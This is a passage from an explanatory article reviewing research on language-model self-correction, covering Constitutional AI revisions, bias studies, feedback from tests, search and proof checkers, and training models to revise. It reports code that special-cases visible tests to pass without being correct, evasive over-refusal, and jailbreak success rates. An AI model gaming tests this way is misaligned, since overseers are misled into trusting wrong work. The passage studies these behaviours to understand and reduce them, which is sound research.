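| Substantive revision | The bat costs $1.00 more, so the ball costs ($1.10 − $1.00) / 2 = $0.05. |

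The cosmetic revision changes most of the words, so it would count as the bigger change by edit distance, and it may be easier to follow. The substantive revision keeps the original sentence but divides by two, because the 10 cents left after subtracting the price difference has to cover the price of the ball twice.

Putting each answer back into the question shows which one is right. If the ball costs $0.10, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, which is too much. If the ball costs $0.05, the bat costs $1.05 and the total is $1.10.

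A right answer could still be a lucky guess, so the next check is whether the revision has removed the faulty step. The cosmetic revision still treats the remaining 10 cents as the price of one ball. Changing the total to $1.30 while keeping the same difference tests the method directly, because the faulty method gives 30 cents and the repaired one gives 15.

Many questions have no such simple test, and another model may have to judge the revision. Zhou found that the judge should commit to its own answer before it considers the one under review. When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first, even with the other answer in view. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, since a judge that also arrives at 10 cents will approve the cosmetic revision.

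## Does revision make answers less harmful or biased?

Developers also use revision to remove dangerous, insulting or prejudiced content from answers, either while someone is using the model or in advance to produce training data. Revision often works better for this than for maths, but less harmful answers can be less helpful. Some of the best-known results come from giving the model instructions before it answers, so they do not test revision.

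### Training on revised answers

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. The first stage worked as follows:

- **First answer.** The model receives a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app for the job.
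- **Critique.** A second prompt, based on one of the principles, asks the model how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. It replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
- **Revised answer.** A third prompt asks the model to remove the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
- **Further rounds.** The software picks a principle at random for each round and repeats the process until there are four revisions.
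- **Fine-tuning.** The developers pair the original prompt with each revised answer and train a pretrained model on these pairs.

Constitutional AI uses the model's first answer and the critique only to produce a better answer, and leaves both out of the training text. Chain of hindsight, by contrast, keeps bad answers in the training text and labels them. After fine-tuning on the better answers, the Constitutional AI model gives less harmful answers on its first try.

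The team generated more than 730,000 revisions from 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. To keep the model helpful, they added answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. In a second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle, and these choices helped train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

### What the revisions and critiques added

A reward model trained on human comparisons gave higher harmlessness scores after each of the four revisions, while its helpfulness scores fell. Bai and colleagues read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later improvements were less obvious. They also warn that the reward model is less reliable at high scores.

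The critique mattered less than it did in Self-Refine. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but large models did almost as well when they revised directly. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original answers. The model did not need an accurate critique because the revision prompt already specified what to remove. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

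In conversations with crowdworkers, the model fine-tuned on revisions was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. Constitutional AI produced the least harmful model only after its reinforcement learning stage. That stage started from the model fine-tuned on revisions, so it is hard to say how much each stage contributed.

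The method also depends on good revisions. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) describes a replication with Llama 3-8B that improved harmlessness by 40% and lowered helpfulness by 9%. The model's output also degraded, which the paper attributes to revisions that weren't good enough to train on.

### Asking for an unbiased answer in advance

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model would avoid bias if told to. It compared three kinds of prompt on models with 810 million to 175 billion weights.

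| Condition | What the model received or did |
|---|---|
| Question | Only the question |
| Instruction | The question and a request for an unbiased answer |
| Instruction and reasoning | The same request, after which the model wrote about how to avoid bias and then answered |

One of the tests was BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right choice is "Can't be determined", while "The grandfather" relies on a stereotype. On questions like this, the instruction lowered the largest model's bias score by about 43%, and adding reasoning lowered it by about 84%.

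Ganguli and colleagues report that the ability to reduce bias when instructed appeared at 22 billion weights. On BBQ, this is partly because smaller models had bias scores near zero, so there was little to reduce. A test of gendered pronouns gives better evidence for the threshold. Without the instruction, models of every size tended to choose "her" more often for jobs that more women hold, with a correlation of about 0.6. The instruction reduced this correlation only in models with at least 22 billion weights.

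Later experiments found the ability in much smaller models. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous age questions from 58.6% to 87.0%. They also cite a model with 3.8 billion weights that could correct itself after safety training.

In the main conditions, Ganguli and colleagues gave the models an instruction before they answered, and any reasoning also came before the choice, so the models had no finished answer to revise. The experiment therefore shows that an instruction can steer a model, which is a different ability from finding bias in something it has already written. In the pronoun test, the largest model could be steered in either direction. The correlation between its pronoun choices and employment statistics fell to about 0 with reasoning added, but rose to nearly 1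 when the model was told to match those statistics.

### What happens when the instruction is repeated

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Zephyr-7B on four text tasks and GPT-4 on two image tasks, instructing the models to improve in every round for five or ten rounds. Scores rose on all six tasks and then levelled off.

On the bias questions, the model improved only in the first round, when it received the instruction with the question and had no answer to revise. Later rounds didn't change the results. On the task of writing less toxic text, scores kept improving until about the sixth round, so the model did improve its earlier answers by revising them.

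Liu and colleagues explain the levelling-off with a "latent concept" c, the moral or immoral leaning that the text activates in the model:

P(answer | text so far) = Σ P(answer | c, text so far) × P(c | text so far), summed over both values of c

Suppose a model gives toxic answers 5% of the time under the moral concept and 60% of the time under the immoral one. If the two concepts are equally likely, 32.5% of its answers will be toxic. If repeated instructions make the moral concept 90% likely, the figure falls to 10.5%. Once the probabilities of the two concepts stop changing, the share of toxic answers levels off.

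The researchers measured the concept of toxicity by training a classifier to recognise it and comparing the classifier's weights with the model's internal states. They measured uncertainty by how much the meaning of sampled answers varied. Both measures fell and then levelled off. A simple classifier used the change in the toxicity measure between two rounds to predict whether uncertainty had risen or fallen, with 83% accuracy. The two measures are therefore related, but the repeated instruction alone could be causing both to change.

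The stable state also depended on the instructions. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the internal measure immediately moved towards toxicity, despite the earlier moral instructions.

Repeated self-critique may be less stable than repeated instructions. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Vicuna-7B's results on bias questions began to worsen after about one round when it relied on its own critiques, but it could benefit from up to three rounds when it was given correct judgments of its answers.

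### Is the correction superficial?

After testing Mistral-7B, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* that a model may give a better answer while keeping the associations behind the worse one. Across 300 prompts from a toxicity test, they found that the revisions followed a similar pattern in 87% of cases, in which the model tended to add inoffensive text and leave the toxic phrase in place.

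In one example, the first answer reported that a footballer had called her opponents "a bunch of cowards". The second added that many people considered the remark toxic and that the player had apologised. The third added more about the consequences but kept the insult. The example is debatable because reporting an insult is different from making one, and the added text criticises the insult.

The model's internal states also changed little. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 2, the worst result in the later layers was about 1.03 and the best about 0.98. Even when the prompts for bias questions included the correct answers, and the model got every question right, its internal states still resembled those for biased statements. The model may have found a shortcut, or the measure may pick up the subject of the text, since a model has to represent a stereotype to reject it.

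Liu, Qi and colleagues tested whether models recognise their own improvements. They showed Mistral-7B two versions of its text from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. Its accuracy was lower than the share of texts it had made less toxic. The test is hard, though, because versions from the same series can be almost identical.

The best evidence against the superficial view comes from *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Four models with 7 or 8 billion weights judged whether descriptions of people fitted common expectations, then reviewed their judgments for stereotypes. The researchers measured how pleasant or unpleasant each model's internal representation of a person was, and how much this varied with attributes such as race and height. The review reduced the variance by 73%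 to 88% on average, depending on the model, which is a fall of about half to two-thirds in standard deviation.

The improvement was uneven. Within individual categories, bias shrank in only 53% to 70% of cases. When Llama-3-8B reviewed its judgments, it moved to a neutral answer for 86.5% of descriptions of heterosexual people but only 48.1% of descriptions of homosexual people.

These findings can be compatible, because the two teams measured different things. A model's internal states can stay close, on average, to those for biased text even as the model begins to treat different groups more alike. Prompting does not change the model's weights. The convergence researchers themselves accept the superficial hypothesis. They suggest that models may have seen similar conversations in pretraining, which would explain how an instruction can improve an answer without removing the bias.

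### Why harm can be easier to revise than reasoning

Harmful or biased answers are often easier to recognise than wrong maths solutions. Instructions for hacking a neighbour's wifi are obviously harmful, and the prompt includes a principle that describes the problem, while a wrong maths solution can look exactly like a right one until someone works through it. Harmful or biased answers are also easier to correct, because a model can refuse a dangerous request without knowing how to carry it out, and "Can't be determined" is always one of the options on BBQ.

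Wang and colleagues suggest that models can judge harm accurately enough to correct it. They proved that, in a simplified setting, a transformer can use ratings of earlier answers to improve the next one. Answers in this setting are lists of numbers. For a better answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂, the step simplifies to

new answer = old answer + 2ηβ(y₁ − y₂)

Here η is the size of the step and β is a weight between 0 and 1. The new answer moves in the direction that leads from the worse answer to the better one. If the critique ranks the two answers in the wrong order, the new answer moves in the opposite direction. The proof shows that a transformer can work this way, but it doesn't show that language models do.

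The team then had models answer, check their answers and answer again. On BBQ, bias fell most in the categories where the models' checks were most accurate. The method worked even better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The checks were nearly always right, and the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 95% to 1% for one type of jailbreak and from 91% to 29% for another. These prompts were all harmful, though, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly.

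Harm tests can also make revision look safer than it is. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, many first answers are harmful, so revision has many chances to improve an answer and few to make a good one worse. A harmlessness score also doesn't measure whether revision has made a good answer useless.

### What a less harmful answer can cost

Evasion is the most familiar drawback of training models to be less harmful. Anthropic's earlier models often replied to sensitive questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain its objections instead, and they report that the final Constitutional AI model was almost never evasive. With too much reinforcement learning, however, it became harsh or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies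 to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

An instruction to avoid bias can also make a model ignore evidence. BBQ has a second version of each question in which the text gives the answer, for example by saying that the grandson was struggling with the app, so "Can't be determined" is wrong. Ganguli and colleagues found that accuracy on these questions stayed high with every prompt, but *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that self-debiasing prompts lowered it sharply. Studies that use only the ambiguous questions, as Liu and colleagues' did, cannot detect this drop in accuracy.

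Sometimes the bias changes direction. In another of Ganguli and colleagues' tests, a model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student, and the researchers changed only the student's race. With no instruction to ignore race, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one. With that instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. Ganguli and colleagues note that some people would consider this a fair correction for past injustice, but it isn't what the prompt asked for.

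### Newer models and hiring decisions

Most of these tests of finished answers used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A more recent result suggests that revision adds little once training has removed most of the measured bias. *Self-Debias* (2026) trained a model to correct its own biases, and the model scored 97.0% on BBQ. Another round of self-refinement raised this score to 97.1% but lowered the average across eight tests of bias and reasoning from 81.7% to 81.5%.

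Bias in hiring decisions is harder to correct through revision because it may not be visible in any single answer. A score of 7 out of 10 for a job applicant looks reasonable on its own. The bias appears only when someone submits the same CV under a different name and gets a different score, and a model reviewing one answer cannot make that comparison.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. According to the summary in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), simple instructions failed once the prompts included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates.

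Other studies found bias in the same direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every gender bias it detected favoured women. The paper suggests that safety training may have overcorrected an earlier bias, but it did not test this. The direction can also depend on the wording of the job advert. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models favoured non-White candidates when the advert used inclusive language, while Mistral favoured White candidates when the advert used language associated with exclusion.

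Like Ganguli and colleagues' study, these studies mainly test how the prompt affects a model's answer, and some of the models they test are well behind current ones. For now, changing the input may work better than asking for fairness. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women when scoring Japanese CVs, and explicit fairness instructions did not solve the problem. Removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all the difference.

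## How much does outside feedback help?

In most of the experiments so far, a model reviewed its answer using only its own judgment. Outside feedback changes the problem in two ways. It can supply information that the model lacked when it wrote the first answer, such as what a program prints when it runs. A reliable check can also stop the software from revising an answer that is already right. If only answers that fail such a check go back for revision, the break rate is 0, and accuracy after revision becomes

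p + (1 − p)f

If feedback correctly identifies the wrong answers and the model revises only those, its final accuracy can't be lower than its initial accuracy p. Oracle labels also prevent a drop in experiments, but users don't have them. Programmers, however, can run tests on a program before anyone knows the correct code.

### From a verdict to an explanation

Some feedback reveals much more than other feedback. Suppose a model has to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. It writes `return sorted(nums)[-2]`, which sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. This fails when the largest number appears twice. The table shows six kinds of feedback, roughly in order of how much they reveal.

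| Feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The program is wrong. |
| Failed test | For the list [4, 9, 9], the program returned 9 instead of 4. |
| Error message | The program crashed on line 2 with the list [4], which has no second number. |
| Retrieved document | A manual page explains that `set` removes duplicates. |
| Located error | The mistake is in `sorted(nums)`. |
| Explanation | The largest number can appear twice, so remove duplicates before sorting. |

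*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested how much extra detail in feedback helps. A model that gave a wrong answer received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. In the first condition, the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!" In the second, the model explained its own mistake after seeing the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation from the same material. The software hid the final answer if an explanation revealed it.

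GPT-4.1 mini's explanations worked best. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME 2024 maths exam and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. These scores were 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with the verdict alone. All three conditions used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the differences between them are better evidence of feedback's effect than the total gains are.

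The models made surprisingly poor use of the verdict. On multiple-choice questions, a model could eventually find the right answer by trying each remaining option in turn, but the models often returned to one or two options that had already been marked wrong.

### Repairing a program that fails a test

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, divide code repair into four steps. For the second-largest number, they would go like this:

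- **Write.** The model writes `return sorted(nums)[-2]`.
- **Run.** The software runs two tests. The list [7, 3, 5] gives 5, as it should, but [4, 9, 9] gives 9 instead of 4.
- **Explain.** The model reads the task, the program and the failed test, and writes that the program counts the two 9s as different numbers.
- **Repair.** The model reads the explanation as well and changes the line to `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]`.

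The software then runs the tests again. Both pass, so the loop stops. The failed test gave the model an input that exposed the fault, but the model still had to work out the cause.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loop in which the model explains its own code in plain language and compares the explanation with the task. With unit tests, the method raised accuracy by up to 12% on translating C++ into Python and on the MBPP programming problems. On Spider, where the model writes database queries and has no tests, accuracy rose by 2% to 3% overall and by 9% on the hardest queries.

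One of their database examples shows how running code can help even without a test. The task is to list customers who have both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The first query selects orders with either status, so it includes customers who have only one of the two. The second selects orders with both statuses and returns an empty table, because an order can have only one status. The third finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps the names that appear in both. The empty table suggested that the second query was wrong but didn't show the correct result, so the model had to judge that itself.

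### Does repair beat a fresh attempt?

Tests also help without repair, since the software can sample many programs and keep one that passes. Olausson and colleagues therefore gave repair and repeated sampling the same budget, counting every initial and repaired program. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, an open model from Meta, on Python problems from HumanEval and the harder APPS collection.

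Repair did better when more of the budget went to first programs. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for an APPS problem and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each one ten times, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. With more first programs, it is more likely that one is close to correct, while ten repairs of a badly conceived program may all fail.

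GPT-4's best result on APPS was 8% above sampling fresh programs. GPT-3.5 gained little overall, but its success rate on competition-level problems was up to 34% higher than with fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they counted all the generated text, including the explanations.

Chen and colleagues report a more positive result: their method could match systems that sampled over ten times as many programs. One likely reason is how each study handled newly sampled programs. When Chen and colleagues had few or no tests, they had to pick one program by a vote on the programs' outputs, which could miss a correct one. Olausson and colleagues ran every program against the full set of tests, so a single correct program was enough to succeed.

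The explanation step was the weak point. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, then had GPT-4 repair the programs using either its own explanations or the human ones. The table shows how often the repaired program passed.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanation | Person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
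| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Of 80 explanations from GPT-4, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 written by people. Some of the people's explanations also expressed uncertainty, while none of GPT-4's did. A failed test had shown that GPT-4's program was wrong, but GPT-4 often could not identify the error. Even with a person's explanation, nearly half of the repairs failed.

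These results come from 2023 models on short, self-contained problems with complete tests. Coding agents now work on large projects, where the task description is often incomplete and most of the code has no tests.

### Search engines, interpreters and toxicity scores

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to other tools. The model answers, checks the answer with a tool, writes a critique that includes the tool's output, and revises. The tool was Google search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for maths, and Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, for offensive text. The researchers also ran each loop without the tool. The table gives their results for ChatGPT. F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

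| Task | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions (F1) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA, trivia (F1) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions (F1) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| SVAMP, school maths | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| TabMWP, maths with tables | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
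| Prompts leading to toxic text (lower is better) | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

Search made a large difference on the factual questions, where the average gain was 7.7 points with it and 2.3 without it. To check whether revision added anything beyond search, Gou and colleagues also tested ReAct, a method in which the model searches while working out its first answer. CRITIC scored 8.2 points higher than ReAct on average, but ReAct was a weak baseline on TriviaQA, where it did worse than ChatGPT without search. On HotpotQA, where ReAct worked well, CRITIC's lead was only 2.7 points.

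Most of the maths gain came without the interpreter. ChatGPT improved by 12 points on TabMWP without it and by 14 with it. An interpreter catches a program that crashes, but if a faulty program runs and returns a number, the output doesn't show that the number is wrong. A unit test is more useful because it includes the correct result. With the older text-davinci-003, revision lowered the SVAMP score from 84.0% to 80.7%, with or without the interpreter.

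The toxicity result looks the most impressive, but Perspective supplied both the feedback and the final score. Some of the improvement may be in Perspective's ratings rather than in how offensive a person would find the text. Gou and colleagues found that revision without Perspective's feedback made the text slightly more toxic.

### A checker for proofs

Proof checkers give much stronger feedback than interpreters do. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. If a step fails, the checker reports which one and what remains to be proved. The model can then repair that part and keep the rest. If the whole proof passes, it needs no revision.

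Language models check proofs less dependably than formal proof checkers do. Moshkov and colleagues' models all accepted a wrong Olympiad proof, and a proof checker would have rejected a formal version of it. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports a perfect score on formal versions of the 2026 Olympiad problems, but that score does not show how much repairing earlier attempts contributed compared with making fresh ones.

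A proof checker verifies only the theorem it receives, so if someone translates the original problem incorrectly, the model can prove the wrong theorem and still pass.

### A more favourable benchmark

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found large gains from self-correction even without outside help. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, covers common sense, maths and code, and compares intrinsic, external and fine-tuned methods. The table gives the average accuracy of nine models, in percent. RARR searches the web for evidence about an answer and edits the answer to match it.

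| Method | Outside help | CommonsenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 80.0 | 18.6 | 86.5 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Step-by-step prompt | No | 78.0 | 16.5 | 92.0 | 72.6 | 60.1 |
| RCI | No | 76.3 | 20.0 | 87.0 | 74.9 | 67.5 |
| Chain of verification | No | 78.5 | 37.4 | 92.2 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Self-Refine | No | 81.1 | 40.7 | 91.7 | 81.8 | – |
| Reflexion without tools | No | 63.9 | 19.3 | 67.6 | 65.0 | – |
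| Reflexion with tools | Yes | 82.2 | 26.9 | 89.9 | 81.4 | – |
| RARR | Yes | 80.6 | 36.8 | 88.9 | 82.8 | 77.4 |

The biggest gains are on GPQA, but the first answers there are suspiciously bad. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and six of the nine models started below that. GPT-3.5 also started with higher scores than the stronger GPT-4o on both GPQA and MATH. A likely explanation is that many first answers were missing or unreadable, a format problem that *The Calibration Floor* reports.

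Other choices also favour self-correction. On five of the tests, the paper's reported average gain matches the individual results only if Reflexion without tools, the worst method, is left out. Including it would cut the average gain on HotpotQA from 2.8 points to 0.8. A sample record of a Reflexion run contains the message "Answer is CORRECT", so at least that run used an oracle label. The study also does not compare self-correction with a vote among fresh answers that uses the same amount of compute. For these reasons, it is weak evidence against the stricter studies of intrinsic self-correction.

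A separate test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more informative because it reports fix and break rates. On the three hardest sets of questions, chain of verification fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. RARR, which searches for evidence, fixed 47.1% and broke 4.5%. If those rates stayed the same, chain of verification would help a model whose initial accuracy was below about 84%, and RARR would help one below about 91%. Searching for evidence seems to have improved both rates.

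The extra accuracy took more model calls and more tokens. On 150 MATH problems, a first answer took one call and 791 tokens, and was right 68.5% of the time. RATT, which combines web search with several drafts, took three calls and 2,185 tokens and reached 78.7%. Some of the other call and token counts are hard to believe. Tie and colleagues list chain of verification at one call, though it has four separate prompts, and RARR at 533 tokens, fewer than the first answer alone.

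For fine-tuned methods, the paper gives only one baseline for four different starting models. SuperCorrect, which starts from a Qwen maths model, scored 84.3% on GSM8K, 27.6 points above that baseline, but the gain may come from the choice of model as much as from training it to correct itself.

### When good feedback does not fix the answer

Jiang and colleagues' main finding, which they call feedback friction, was that models stop improving before they have used all the good feedback they receive. Most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15 to 25 points below the estimated ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. The ceiling is the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback.

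The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the causes of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made, with and without extended thinking. Depending on the test, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using good feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. Some of the groups were small, however. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of 15 points is a difference of four or five problems.

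The models fell short partly because they repeated earlier answers. When the software sampled 25 new answers and discarded any the model had already tried, accuracy rose, though not to the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between friction and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

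Friction may be more than one problem. The researchers describe it as resistance, but they use the term both for a model that ignores an explanation and for one that follows it and makes another mistake. In one task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers using unfamiliar rules based on hexadecimal arithmetic, and none scored above 20% after ten tries. A person who understood the rules perfectly could still make a mistake in a calculation that long.

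In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on maths, logic and sport questions. When a model answered incorrectly, it was given the right answer alongside its own reasoning and wrote a short hint, which was not allowed to give the answer away. It then tried the question again with the hint.

With hints, the models' accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average. Telling them only that they had been wrong raised it by 2.45 points, although that average covers fewer combinations of model and task. The hints therefore added little. Some of the largest gains without hints came on questions with few options. For example, one model gained 11 points on yes-or-no questions about sport, where learning that one answer is wrong reveals the right one.

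Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan read the hints and found that long ones often repeated themselves or strayed from the problem. They argue that a model that can't find its mistake when it has the right answer is unlikely to find it without that answer. That is plausible for models of this size, but a model might understand its mistake and still be unable to write a hint that helps without revealing the answer, a skill the test required and ordinary correction does not.

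### Passing the tests without being right

A loop that stops when the tests pass can stop on a wrong program. In the earlier example, the model could have added a rule to its function that returns the smallest number whenever the list contains a duplicate. The list [4, 9, 9] would then give 4 and [7, 3, 5] would still give 5, so both tests would pass. But [1, 4, 9, 9] would give 1 instead of 4.

On MBPP, Chen and colleagues showed the model one test for each problem and kept two for the final score, so the model had to consider whether its program was right even after it passed that test. Without hidden tests, the feedback loop can miss incorrect programs that pass the visible tests, as Reflexion did on MBPP when it relied on tests the model had written.

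The risk is greatest on hard problems. Suppose that each attempt has a chance r of being right, that right programs always pass, and that a wrong program passes with probability q. If the software keeps sampling fresh programs until one passes, the chance that the accepted program is right is

r / (r + (1 − r)q)

If 20% of a model's programs are right, and the tests accept every right program and 10% of wrong ones, about 71% of accepted programs are right. On a harder problem, where only 2% of the model's programs are right, that share falls to 17%. More attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but they do not raise the share of accepted programs that are right. Repair could lower it, because a model that has seen the failed test can write code to fit that one case, which makes wrong programs more likely to pass. Better tests that accept only 1% of wrong programs would raise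 the share on the harder problem from 17% to 67%.

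## Can a model be trained to correct itself?

Many questions can't be checked by running a test or looking up a source, so a model in use often has to revise its answers without outside help. Developers can still train it to do this, because they have the right answers to the training questions and can use them to demonstrate or reward good revisions.

### Fine-tuning on corrected answers

The obvious method is to pair wrong answers with right answers to the same questions and fine-tune a model to write the right one after reading the wrong one. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, used one model to write first answers and trained a separate "corrector" to revise them:

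- The first model writes several answers to each training question, and the software scores them.
- The software pairs answers with higher-scoring answers to the same question. It favours pairs with a large improvement and similar wording, so that the corrector learns to edit an answer and keep what is good in it.
- The corrector trains on these pairs, and its own revisions join the pool for the next round.

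In one example, the problem is to find how many hours Jennifer spends grooming her two dogs in 30 days if she grooms each for 20 minutes a day. The first program returned 1,200, the number of minutes. The corrector added a line that divides by 60.

When GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, filled both roles, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.6% to 21.3%. It reached 24.2% when the software used oracle labels to send only wrong answers to the corrector. The 3-point difference comes from right answers that the corrector made wrong, about a third of those it received. The corrector fixed about 17% of the wrong answers. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 33%.

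Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, trained a single model to do both jobs, using a method they call RISE. The model attempts a problem several times in a row, and the software follows each attempt with a better answer, taken either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 samples by the model itself. The model then trains on these sequences, with more weight on the better answers, and the process can repeat with the newly trained model. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training.

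| Model and source of better answers | One answer | Vote among five independent answers | Vote among five successive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, stronger model | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B, stronger model | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B, own samples | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, own samples | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

Successive revisions beat the same number of independent answers only when a stronger model had supplied the corrections. Qu and colleagues ran only one round of training on the models' own samples and expected more rounds to help. They did not expect the method to help with questions that require facts the model lacks, and thought it would encourage the model to make things up in those cases.

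In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning on a model's own data more closely, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 500 problems from the MATH collection. One version used pairs of wrong and right answers. Another followed STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), in which a model trains on its own successful solutions. Success here meant revising a wrong answer into a right one. They also added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

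| Training | First answer | Revised answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pairs, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Without training, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. After paired fine-tuning, revision raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. The training mainly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, and barely increased the number of wrong answers it fixed. With right-to-right examples added to the pairs, revision no longer changed any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

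### Why the examples don't teach correction

One cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The wrong answers in the training set came from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. Kumar and colleagues found that as training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

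In their programming tests, too, paired fine-tuning taught Gemini 1.0 Pro to fix another model's errors but not its own. Its success at repairing faulty programs by PaLM 2 rose from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs on HumanEval, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

The other cause is collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then barely changes it. Kumar and colleagues measured this by the edit distance between the two answers, divided by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer. After either kind of fine-tuning, the model often made no edits, although nearly half of its first answers were wrong. Fine-tuning on correction examples can still have some effect, since it reduced the blind spot for planted errors in Tsui's tests.

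Training on-policy, with data the model produces in its current state, removes the distribution shift but not the collapse. Kumar and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model generated both answers anew and received a reward if the revised one was right. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped proposing a different second answer. On the training problems, a model that answers correctly at first and repeats itself receives the same reward as one that makes a mistake and corrects it, but only the habit of correcting helps when the first answer to a new problem is wrong.

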